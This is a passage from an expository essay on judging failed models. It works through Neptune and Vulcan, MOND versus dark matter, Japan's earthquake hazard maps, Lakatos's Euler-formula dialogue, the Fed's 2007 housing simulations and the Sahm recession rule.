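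Probability theory offers a way to share out the blame. Let $m$ be the probability of the model before the failure and $a$ the probability that the other assumptions are all true, and treat the two as independent. If the failure is impossible when both are true and equally likely in every other case, then afterward

$$P(M \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{m(1-a)}{1-ma}$$

Most of the blame falls on whichever part people trusted less.

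### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus, calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He couldn't fit both the recent observations and some older ones, made by astronomers who had mistaken the planet for a star, so he left the older ones out. Uranus soon strayed from his tables. By the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes from its predicted place, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

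The errors in Bouvard's predictions for Uranus could have come from his choice of data, from Newton's law of gravitation, or from the assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law might be slightly off at so great a distance. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France assumed an unseen planet and worked backward from the errors to its position. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted spot. Le Verrier had put the planet's orbit about a fifth too far out and given it twice its real mass, but Galle needed only the direction to look in, which Le Verrier had right.

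Le Verrier found a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the known planets explained most but not all of this movement. In 1859 he put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds per century, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused it. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced a new planet, soon known as Vulcan. He later calculated that it might cross the Sun in March 1877, but observers around the world saw nothing. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky near the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no planet there.

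In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, moves the perihelion forward on each orbit by an angle of

$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2\, a\,(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ the average radius of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times a century, which gives 43. Einstein had no constant to adjust, although he knew the answer he was hoping for. Two years earlier he had tried a draft of the theory on Mercury and got only 18.

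### Whether anyone could have told the cases apart

Both anomalies appeared at an edge of the law's tested range, since Uranus was the farthest known planet from the Sun and Mercury the closest. A rule such as "doubt the law in new conditions" would therefore have applied equally to both. Airy had reasonable grounds to suspect the law in the case of Uranus, but he was wrong.

An unseen planet could escape notice more easily beyond Uranus than inside Mercury's orbit. A planet beyond Uranus would be faint and slow, and astronomers had recorded Neptune several times before 1846 without recognizing it. A planet inside Mercury's orbit large enough to explain the anomaly in Mercury's motion ought to have been bright during eclipses and should sometimes have crossed the Sun's face. Le Verrier saw this difficulty, and at first he preferred a swarm of small bodies to a single planet.

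Suppose that astronomers were 95 percent sure of Newton's law each time, 50 percent sure that nothing unseen was disturbing Uranus, and 95 percent sure that nothing unseen was disturbing Mercury. The formula then gives:

| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law (Uranus) | 95% | 90% |
| No unseen body near Uranus | 50% | 5% |
| Newton's law (Mercury) | 95% | 49% |
| No unseen body near Mercury | 95% | 49% |

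The percentages are invented, and someone who thought the swarm plausible would have chosen a figure lower than 95 for Mercury. But the calculation shows why it made sense to respond differently to the two failures, even before anyone searched for an unseen body. Astronomers had less reason to blame such a body for Mercury's behavior, and therefore more reason to doubt the law.

The errors in Uranus's orbit also gave astronomers more information than the error in Mercury's. Neptune had sped Uranus up before 1822 and held it back afterward, so the changing errors indicated where Neptune was. Mercury's error was a steady extra turn of its orbit, a single number that many combinations of mass and distance could have produced. Observers therefore didn't know where to point a telescope, which made Vulcan harder to find and to disprove.

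Doubting Newton's law of gravity was of little use without a better law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is $2+\delta$, the perihelion moves forward by about $\pi\delta$ on every orbit, whatever the orbit's size, and Hall chose $\delta$ to give Mercury its 43 arcseconds per century. But the Moon goes around the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit should have turned by about 140 extra arcseconds in that time. A few years later, Ernest Brown's detailed calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. Hall's change matched Mercury's orbit, which he had used to choose $\delta$, but failed for the Moon's, whereas Einstein's theory later correctly predicted how far the Sun bends starlight.

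### Dark matter or different gravity

Astronomers now face the same choice on a much larger scale. By Newton's law, gas or stars orbiting at a distance $r$ from a galaxy's center move at a speed of $\sqrt{GM/r}$, where $M$ is the mass inside the orbit. Beyond the visible disk, $M$ should hardly grow, so anything twice as far out should move about 29 percent more slowly. Since the 1970s, Vera Rubin, Kent Ford, Albert Bosma and others have found that the speeds barely drop.

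Most astronomers conclude that galaxies sit inside large clouds of *dark matter*, which gives off no light. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, Newton's rule fails when the acceleration is far below $a_0$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ meters per second squared. The true acceleration is then $\sqrt{a_N a_0}$, where $a_N$ is what Newton's law gives. Setting this equal to $v^2/r$, the acceleration of anything moving in a circle, gives

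$$v^4 = G M a_0$$

The distance has dropped out, so the speed stays the same however far out one looks. It is about 176 kilometers per second for a galaxy with 60 billion times the Sun's mass in visible matter.

Milgrom was right that these conditions were new. Even Neptune's acceleration is more than 50,000 times $a_0$, so observations of the solar system had hardly tested the law at accelerations near $a_0$. His formula also did well on galaxies that observers measured only later, including faint, spread-out ones in which the effect should be large. In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert compared 153 galaxies and found that they could predict the actual acceleration from the visible matter alone, with very little scatter. This is surprising if most of the mass is a separate substance, because its share could easily vary from one galaxy to the next. Defenders of dark matter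 answer that galaxy formation could produce such a regularity.

MOND does worse on larger scales. Even with Milgrom's formula, galaxy clusters need roughly twice as much mass as astronomers can see, so its defenders have had to propose unseen matter too. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, lagged behind, but the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass stayed with the clusters' own galaxies. The pattern in the oldest light in the universe also fits a model with about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version of MOND in 2021 that fits this pattern too, but only by adding new fields that behaved much like dark matter in the early universe.

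Pairs of stars that are far apart offer a cleaner test, since such a pair should contain no significant dark matter. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported that these stars attract each other about 40 percent more strongly than Newton's law implies, which would support MOND. In 2024 Indranil Banik and colleagues found that Newton's law fitted data from the same satellite better than MOND did. Much of their disagreement is about how many pairs contain a third star too faint to see, and researchers were still arguing about it in 2025.

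Nobody had confirmed a detection of a dark matter particle by the end of 2025. In December, the team running the LUX-ZEPLIN detector in South Dakota reported that 417 days of data contained no sign of the light particles it was looking for. A month earlier, Tomonori Totani had described a glow of gamma rays around our galaxy that dark matter could produce, though the signal seems too strong to fit observations of small nearby galaxies.

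Failed searches for dark matter particles count against particular kinds of particle much more than against dark matter itself, because dark matter might affect ordinary matter only through gravity, in which case no such detector would ever find it. Critics compare these searches with the hunt for Vulcan, but a planet near the Sun has to reflect light. Since failed searches cannot easily prove dark matter's defenders wrong, the defenders need other evidence. Their evidence is that about the same proportion of dark matter fits observations of the oldest light, galaxy clusters and the bending of light by gravity. On balance this favors dark matter, but it doesn't explain why Milgrom's formula works so well for individual galaxies.

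Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, analyzes the dispute by separating whether a model is a good tool for answering a question from whether it resembles its target. She argues that extending a model to a new domain depends on the resemblance. On this view, someone can use MOND to predict a galaxy's rotation without having reason to expect it to work for a cluster. The same is true of a dark matter model that fits a galaxy only when modelers adjust the shape of the cloud.

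### Models that give only probabilities

In the planetary cases, the prediction was plainly false. A forecaster who gives a flood a 1 percent chance has not contradicted herself when the flood comes. The flood may still be good evidence against her model, if another model made it more likely. Bayes's theorem, in terms of odds, is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{rival})}$$

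Suppose people think the model is 10 times as likely to be right as its rival, and that the model gave the flood a 1 percent chance while the rival gave it 20 percent. After the flood, the odds are 10 × 0.01/0.20 = 0.5, or 2 to 1 against the model, even though both had allowed for the flood.

An improbable result is evidence against a model only if a rival model makes that result more probable. Any exact sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, but a sequence with no pattern is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. *Probabilistic empiricism* makes a related point about Mayo's severe tests, that researchers test a hypothesis against the relevant alternatives in a given context rather than against every conceivable one.

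People can also invent the rival after the flood. Someone could claim that this flood was bound to happen on this date, which gives it a probability of 100 percent. But there are thousands of possible claims like this, one for each flood that might have happened, and whatever credibility they have must be divided among them. Odds of 1 to 10 for the 20 percent rival are justified only if people had reasons to take it that seriously before the flood.

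### The Japanese earthquake map

Seismologists have been arguing along these lines about *hazard maps*, which engineers use to write building codes. Mapmakers estimate where earthquakes will happen, how often, how large they will be and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. They then combine the probabilities for each site, a method called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. If shaking above some level happens once in $T$ years on average, the chance of at least one such event in $t$ years is

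$$p = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

Many earthquake hazard maps show the level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period $T$ of 475 years.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan caused a tsunami that left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) write in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that the government's 2010 map had given the area less than a 0.1 percent chance of damaging shaking in 30 years. That is less than once in 30,000 years on average.

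The mapmakers had assumed that earthquakes off the coast would not go much above magnitude 8 and that segments of the trench there would not break together, but five broke at once. The magnitude limit fitted a pattern seismologists had noticed in 1980, when all known magnitude 9 earthquakes had come from places where young ocean floor was sliding quickly under another plate. The pattern appeared because records were short and such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide. It had already failed in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the pattern allowed about 8. Geologists had also described traces of a large tsunami that hit Tohoku in 869, but the mapmakers had not yet taken them into account.

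An earlier opinion piece, *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2011), quoted Geller's view that the map and the methods behind it were "flawed and should be discarded". His evidence was that since 1979 every Japanese earthquake that killed ten or more people had happened where the map showed a relatively low probability. Stein, Geller and Liu added that the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake also occurred on faults that maps had rated as low hazards.

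Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* that the critics had misunderstood the method and confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. The map gave the chance of strong shaking at each place, while deaths also depend on how many people live there and how well they build. Most of the victims at Tohoku drowned in the tsunami, which a shaking map does not forecast.

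The reply weakens Geller's evidence but does not excuse the estimate for Tohoku. Suppose a rival map had allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake there about once in 1,000 years, which the traces from 869 made reasonable before 2011. It would have given strong shaking about a 3 percent chance in 30 years. That is still low, but it is 30 times the official probability, so the earthquake would turn odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the official map into 3 to 1 against it. This counts against an assumption about one trench. It is much weaker evidence against the method, which would also have produced the rival map.

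Defenders of a map can also say that the event was bad luck. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015), in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance*, point out that Japan raised its mapped hazard after Tohoku. Lottery operators don't change the odds because somebody has won, unless they think the old odds were wrong. This is a fair objection to anyone who blames luck and revises the map anyway, though it is consistent to revise the numbers and keep the method.

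### Counting sites

Luck can explain one surprise, but it becomes a worse explanation as surprises accumulate. If ten independent sites each have a 10 percent chance of exceeding their mapped shaking, the number that do should vary as follows:

| Sites that exceed the map | Chance, if the map is right |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% |

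If one or two of the ten sites exceeded their mapped values, that would mean little, but five would be strong evidence that the map is wrong. Ten sites are still too few to reliably detect a moderately bad map. If the true chance at each site were 30 percent instead of the map's 10 percent, five or more sites would exceed their mapped values only 15 percent of the time. With 100 independent sites, 20 or more would do so about once in 500 trials if the map were correct, and 99 percent of the time if the true chance were 30 percent.

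The sites have to be independent, but one earthquake shakes many of them at once. If ten sites were so close together that shaking exceeded the mapped level at all of them or none, the chance of all ten exceeding it would be 10 percent. The hundreds of places that shook on March 11, 2011 therefore provide little more evidence than a single site would.

Choosing the sites after the earthquakes also biases the count, because even a perfect map will seem to predict too little shaking at places picked because they shook hard. Weather forecasts judged only on record-breaking days have the same problem. Stein, Geller and Liu acknowledge that tests using only large earthquakes are biased against the maps in this way. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (2018), Vanneste, Stein and colleagues simulated the shaking of an area many times and compared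 it with a map built from the same assumptions. The map was right on average, but rare large earthquakes still caused much stronger shaking than it showed.

A hazard map can also be exceeded at the intended share of sites and still be useless. For example, a map that showed impossibly strong shaking at nine sites in ten and none at the tenth would be exceeded at 10 percent of sites, as intended. Stein, Spencer and Brooks therefore recommend several measures, including some based on the difference between the mapped shaking and the strongest shaking that occurred. The choice of measure can change which maps look better. In *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2015) tested Japan's maps against 510 years of recorded shaking. Maps that gave every place the same hazard, or shuffled the hazards at random, came closer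 to the intended share of exceeded sites than the real maps did. But the real maps were better at predicting how strong the shaking would be.

Records that long include earthquakes from before people had instruments, when they recorded the effects on buildings on a scale of *intensity*, whereas maps give physical quantities such as acceleration. Stein, Spencer and Brooks compared Italian maps with a 2,200-year record of intensities and found that the maps greatly overpredicted the shaking. They thought faults in the data were the most likely reason. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations*, found the same mismatch for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France, and traced much of it to the equations that convert acceleration into intensity, which work poorly for very strong shaking. Duhem's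 point applies here, since neither the maps nor the old records were mainly at fault. In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024), Stein says that he had expected serious problems with the maps when the work began ten years earlier, and that there now seems to be "no fundamental problem with them".

This does not settle the dispute about Tohoku, because a map can be roughly right across several countries and badly wrong about one trench. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2016), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis—PSHA—still used*, still reject the method because governments and industry have relied on it for almost 50 years without validating it by objective tests.

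Small earthquakes allow much better tests because there are so many of them. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* compares next-day forecasts that 27 models issued from 2007 to 2018 with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95 percent of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, but only two-thirds were consistent with their locations. This shows that a probabilistic model can fail a test, but passing this one is little evidence of how well a model forecasts a magnitude 9 earthquake.

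### Ontological error

Mapmakers rarely trust a single model. They combine several, with weights, and usually publish the average. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, argue that a test should allow for the whole set of models, and they distinguish three reasons why a forecast and the world can differ:

- *Aleatory variability* is chance. A site with a 10 percent chance of strong shaking sometimes gets it.
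- *Epistemic uncertainty* is what experts know they don't know. They may think the chance is 5, 10 or 15 percent.
- *Ontological error* is a mistake in the whole picture. The true chance lies outside anything that the experts allowed for.

Their test assumes that the true frequency is like a random draw from the experts' distribution. Suppose that experts give equal weight to frequencies of 5, 10 and 15 percent, and that researchers watch 200 independent sites. If 30 sites exceed the mapped shaking, the average forecast of 10 percent looks wrong, because under it the chance of 30 or more is only 1.6 percent. But the chance is about 53 percent under the 15 percent model and 18 percent averaged over the three models, so the test does not reject the experts' overall view. If 60 sites exceed the map, the chance of a count that high is less than one in a million even under the 15 percent model,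 and the researchers should conclude that the experts have made an ontological error.

The Tohoku earthquake looks like such an error, since the map's assumptions did not allow for an earthquake of that size. But a formal test needs many independent results, and the Tohoku earthquake is only about one.

To run the test, researchers first have to decide which observations belong together, which Marzocchi and Jordan call choosing an *experimental concept*. *Some thoughts on the testing of seismic hazard models*, a set of slides by Marzocchi (2023), gives the example of counting the years in which shaking exceeds some level. Researchers could put all years into one group, or separate the years with some sign that earthquakes are more likely. Each choice gives different frequencies, and all of them are correct. NASA's managers had the same difficulty in choosing between 112 flights and six. The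 test does not remove this difficulty, but it forces researchers to state their choice before they count.

Marzocchi and Jordan argue that validation tests only whether a model imitates the real process well enough to be reliable for some purpose. They are replying to some statisticians who think testing a model against the data is pointless because every model is wrong, and who would compare models with each other instead. A more practical problem is that experts can pass the test by being vague. If they gave equal weight to every chance from 0 to 100 percent, every count from 0 to 200 sites would be equally likely, and no result could prove them wrong. Such a forecast would also be useless to an engineer, so the test has to be combined with some reward for precision.

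The largest obstacle is the shortage of data. For volcanoes, Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, know of no case that currently meets all the requirements. Seismologists can gather more data by pooling many sites. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used records from 143 stations over about 50 years and found that three maps that look quite different performed comparably. All three predicted too many cases of the most frequent kind of shaking tested. They were compatible with the records for rarer kinds, but there were few cases of these to count.

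Marzocchi compared two of these Italian maps using about 30 years of records from stations at least 30 kilometers apart. For shaking that happens about once in 50 years, the number of surprises recorded on hard ground was 65 times as probable under the newer map as under the older one. For shaking that happens about once in 475 years, the level many building codes use, the two maps did equally well.

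## How defenders and critics argue from the same failure

When a model's prediction fails, defenders often say that the case lay outside the model's domain, while critics say that the model is flawed. The two sides can agree on nearly every fact and still disagree, as seismologists did over Japan's earthquake maps. A limit that defenders add after a failure may be a discovery about the model or only an excuse. To tell which, it helps to look at how they arrived at the limit and what else follows from it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this problem in mathematics, where the facts are easier to settle than in economics or geology.

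### The hollow cube

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which came out as articles in 1963 and 1964 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue between a teacher and a class. They discuss a formula that Leonhard Euler found in the 18th century for solids with flat faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

$V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

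1. Imagine that the surface is rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The formula is right if $V - E + F$ is now 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take triangles away from the outside, one at a time. Each step removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still stays the same.
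4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. Its inner and outer surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Lakatos has the class try several responses:

- *Surrender*: the formula is false, so they should drop it.
- *Monster-barring*: the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron, so it does not count.
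- *Exception-barring*: the formula holds except for solids with hollows, or only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes.
- *Lemma-incorporation*: they find the step of the proof that the hollow cube breaks and make it a condition of the formula.

The hollow cube breaks step 1 because removing an outer face leaves the inner surface closed, and a closed surface can't be stretched flat. So the class restricts the formula to solids whose surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed.

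Lakatos thought most highly of this last response. Restricting the formula to convex solids is safe but excludes too much, including an L-shaped block for which the formula works (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Excluding only solids with hollows covers only the case that caused the trouble. The condition from the proof keeps the L-shaped block and also excludes a solid that the class has not yet discussed, a picture frame with mitered corners, whose surface won't stretch flat either and which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A cube with a smaller cube standing on one face meets the condition but gives 3. The ring-shaped face around the small cube breaks step 2, so the class has to add another condition.

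Few scientific models come with a proof. But people often know part of why a model works, and after a failure they can check whether that part still held.

In 1970 Lakatos proposed a test for changes to scientific theories. A change is progress if the new version predicts something that the old one did not, and better still if some of the new predictions turn out to be true. Adding an unseen planet to explain the motion of Uranus passed, because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. Restricting a model to fewer cases usually fails the test, because the model then predicts less. A restriction can pass if it comes with a reason, because the reason may imply that the model will fail in other cases too.

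### The Federal Reserve's 2007 simulations

In the summer of 2007 Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported what FRB/US, the Fed's main forecasting model, predicted for a 20 percent fall in American house prices. According to The Economist's later summary, the fall would reduce GDP by about a quarter of a percent and raise unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point if the Fed cut interest rates promptly. House prices did fall by roughly a quarter, and unemployment rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent in October 2009.

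In July 2009 The Economist used these "reassuring" simulations as an example of what was wrong with macroeconomics. Three weeks later Robert Lucas, of the Lucas critique, replied in the magazine with *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009). He wrote that the simulations were a forecast "conditional on a crisis not occurring", and that Mishkin had not presented them as assurance that there would be no crisis. He argued that the recession was a fairly typical mild one, much as the model implied, until the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

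The way Mishkin originally presented the simulations only partly supports this. He gave them in a paper on housing and monetary policy at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He had not overlooked financial instability, but the paper discusses it separately from the ordinary ways in which house prices affect spending, and Lucas quotes no passage in which Mishkin attached the condition to his numbers. The simulations estimated what would happen if house prices fell a long way, and many people would have assumed the estimates included any crisis the fall caused.

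The missing condition matters because the fall in house prices that Mishkin simulated was also a main cause of the crisis. Suppose a 20 percent fall had a one in five chance of setting off a crisis, and a crisis would add 5 points to unemployment. The average increase would then be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.1 points, which is 11 times the 0.1 points forecast for the case without a crisis. A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead planners if nobody tells them how likely the condition is to hold.

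Lucas also argued that economists could not have predicted the crash. His reason was the *efficient-market hypothesis*, which holds that an asset's price already reflects all relevant, generally available information. If a formula reliably forecast crashes a week ahead, people would sell at once and the crash would come a week earlier. Researchers had found exceptions to the hypothesis, but Lucas thought them too small to matter for forecasting the whole economy.

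In *The Map is Not the Territory* (2011), the British economist John Kay agreed that nobody could have had an objective basis for predicting that Lehman would fail on September 15, because investors would have acted on the prediction immediately. But he asked how anyone could know, before this crisis or any future one, that the exceptions were too small to matter. He compared simplified models with physics that ignores air resistance, which is a good approximation for a falling cannonball and a bad one for a feather. People who use such a model have to be willing to put the missing factors back.

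Kay has the stronger argument. Lucas's argument is about when a crash will happen, but the dispute over the simulations is about how much damage a large fall in house prices would do. A seismologist who can't predict when the next earthquake will happen can still estimate the damage it would do. The efficient-market hypothesis doesn't rule out similar estimates for banks that hold mortgage securities.

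Lucas's defense does include a testable claim. He wrote that after Lehman's failure, models very like Mishkin's, combined with the new information, accurately estimated the fall in private spending over the next two quarters. In Lakatos's terms this is the useful part, because it implies that the models work well once they include the information that a crisis has begun. The evidence is mixed. In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, projected that unemployment would peak at about 8 percent with a stimulus program and 9 percent without one. With the program, it reached 10 percent. The error came partly from the data. The first official estimate had the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in late 2008, and later estimates put the figure above 8 percent.

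Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide gave Lucas stronger support in 2015. They fitted a type of pre-crisis model that included risky firms' borrowing costs to data up to autumn 2008. When they added the jump in financial stress late that year, the model predicted a sharp contraction. But they chose the model knowing what had happened, and it includes a financial factor that the simplest models leave out. Their approach is closer to lemma-incorporation than to Lucas's claim that nothing needed fixing.

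### A condition stated in advance

Another Chicago economist, Casey Mulligan, did attach a condition to a forecast. Econbrowser's *Famous Conditional Forecasts from the Real Business Cycle Side* quotes his prediction of October 26, 2008 that, "barring a nuclear war or other violent national disaster," employment would not fall below 134 million or real GDP below $11 trillion. Employment fell below 134 million within months, though no such disaster had occurred.

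GDP stayed above the $11 trillion floor that Mulligan had forecast. Menzie Chinn, who wrote the post, pointed out that Congress had passed a large stimulus program in February 2009. GDP might have fallen below the floor without it, depending on how much one thinks the program helped, and Mulligan had not mentioned stimulus in his forecast. One reader defended the employment forecast by arguing that the program's longer unemployment benefits had discouraged people from working. Chinn answered that employment had already fallen below 134 million when the program became law.

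Disputes over conditions should go this way. Mulligan had said what conditions would excuse a failure, so critics could check whether they had occurred. When a defender suggested a new excuse, it did not fit the dates.

### The Sahm rule

In the United States a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions begin and end, often a year or more afterward. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, wanted a faster signal, so that the government could send people money early in a recession. Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed starting the payments when

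$$\bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \dots, \bar u_{t-12}) \ge 0.5$$

where $\bar u_t$ is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, in percent. In words, unemployment has risen at least half a point above its low of the past year. People now call this the Sahm rule.

Unemployment crossed the Sahm rule's threshold early in each of the six recessions since 1970, on average within three months of the start. Sahm mentioned one earlier false alarm, in 1959, six months before a recession. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) also lists one in November 1976, when no recession followed. The lists may differ because the government revises its unemployment figures and Sahm used the ones available at the time.

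This record was partly due to how Sahm built the rule. According to a press report quoted in The Dangerous Economist (2020), she spent weekends with a large spreadsheet, trying different increases over different periods until a formula caught every recession without false alarms. In Whewell's terms, she accommodated those recessions rather than predicted them. The rule's real tests came after she published it. Unemployment crossed the threshold in the pandemic recession of 2020, but it rose so fast that almost any rule would have worked. The next test was in 2024.

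On August 2, 2024, the government reported that unemployment had risen to 4.3 percent in July, which brought the three-month average to 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60. Share prices fell sharply that day. But the economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter, and employers were still adding jobs. DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026) notes that by April 2026 the NBER had declared no recession for 2024 or 2025.

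A week before the report, Sahm had already written that the rule was "likely overstating the labor market's weakening" because of unusual changes in labor supply after the pandemic and from immigration (reported in Hetzner (2024), *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions*). New arrivals who are looking for work count as unemployed, so they can push the unemployment rate up even if nobody has lost a job. After the report, she said she did not think a recession had begun, though the risk was growing (Daniel (2024), *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

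Her explanation covers only part of the increase. The Congressional Research Service found that almost two-thirds of the rise in unemployment over the previous year came from people who had lost jobs, and about a third from people entering or re-entering the labor force. Subtracting that third from 0.53 leaves about 0.35, well below the threshold. But some of the increase in earlier recessions also came from people entering the labor force. With the same correction, the rule might have signaled some of those recessions later or missed them.

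### Proposed repairs

Economists have proposed several replacements, and they resemble different items in Lakatos's catalogue.

In *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez add a second measurement, how far job vacancies have fallen from their high of the past year. They use whichever is smaller, the rise in unemployment or the fall in vacancies. If the smaller figure is below 0.3 points, their rule gives no signal. At 0.8 the probability of recession is 100 percent, and in between it rises in a straight line. In August 2024 the smaller figure was 0.54, so they put the probability at (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 48 percent. Adding vacancies didn't remove the false alarm, although a forecast of 48 percent is less wrong than a plain yes.

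*A better Sahm rule?* (O'Trakoun and Scavette, 2025) applies Sahm's method to the share of insured workers receiving unemployment benefits, with a threshold of 0.2 points. O'Trakoun and Scavette report that their indicator caught all seven recessions since 1971 without a false alarm. Their change of measure comes close to lemma-incorporation. Sahm's rule works because layoffs feed on themselves, as people who lose their pay spend less and other employers then cut jobs too. Newcomers looking for a first job are not part of that process, and they usually can't claim benefits, so the new indicator leaves them out.

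The San Francisco Fed (2025) looked at states separately. In earlier recessions, about 75 percent of the labor force lived in states where unemployment was accelerating. California, Texas and New York have more than a third of the country's workers, so a jump in one of them can move the national rate even when most of the country is doing fine.

The economists who designed the last two indicators knew what had happened in 2024, so getting that year right is no evidence that the indicators are better. Testing whether they are better will require a new recession or another false alarm from Sahm's rule.

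### The opposite error

Sahm's explanation passes the first part of Lakatos's test because it implies something new. If a growing labor force can raise unemployment without a recession, a shrinking one can hide a recession. Suppose 170 million people are working or looking for work and 7 million of them are unemployed.

| | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 million | 170 million | 4.1% |
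| A million jobs disappear, and nobody leaves the labor force | 8.0 million | 170 million | 4.7% |
| A million jobs disappear, and 900,000 people leave | 7.1 million | 169.1 million | 4.2% |

The second case would set off the rule and the third would not, although the loss of jobs is the same.

The American labor market has since moved in this direction. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country than arrived in 2025, the first net loss in at least half a century. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, attributes the fall to the labor force shrinking by 178,000 people. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force had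 shrunk by a million over the year.

The Sahm indicator was 0.43 in November 2025, close to the threshold, but FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that it had fallen to 0.07 by June. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reports that it was 0.00 in mid-November 2026. That is less reassuring than the same figure would have been in 2019. Economists disagreed about the November report. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while others worried about job losses.

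Pringle (2026), in *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’*, reports that Sahm had already warned policymakers in January 2026 against relying too heavily on her rule in these conditions. Nobody will know whether the rule misses recessions when the labor force is shrinking until a recession happens under those conditions.

The benefits indicator may have a similar gap. Most states stop paying benefits after 26 weeks, and in November about 1.9 million Americans, 28 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27. If employers stop hiring without laying many people off, the number of people on benefits may hardly rise.

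### Mistakes that critics make

Critics sometimes judge a model on a task that nobody proposed it for. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the Sahm rule performs poorly in Japan. That result is useful to anyone who hoped to apply the rule there, but it doesn't refute Sahm, who had said by 2020 that the rule is based on American history and does not carry over to other countries.

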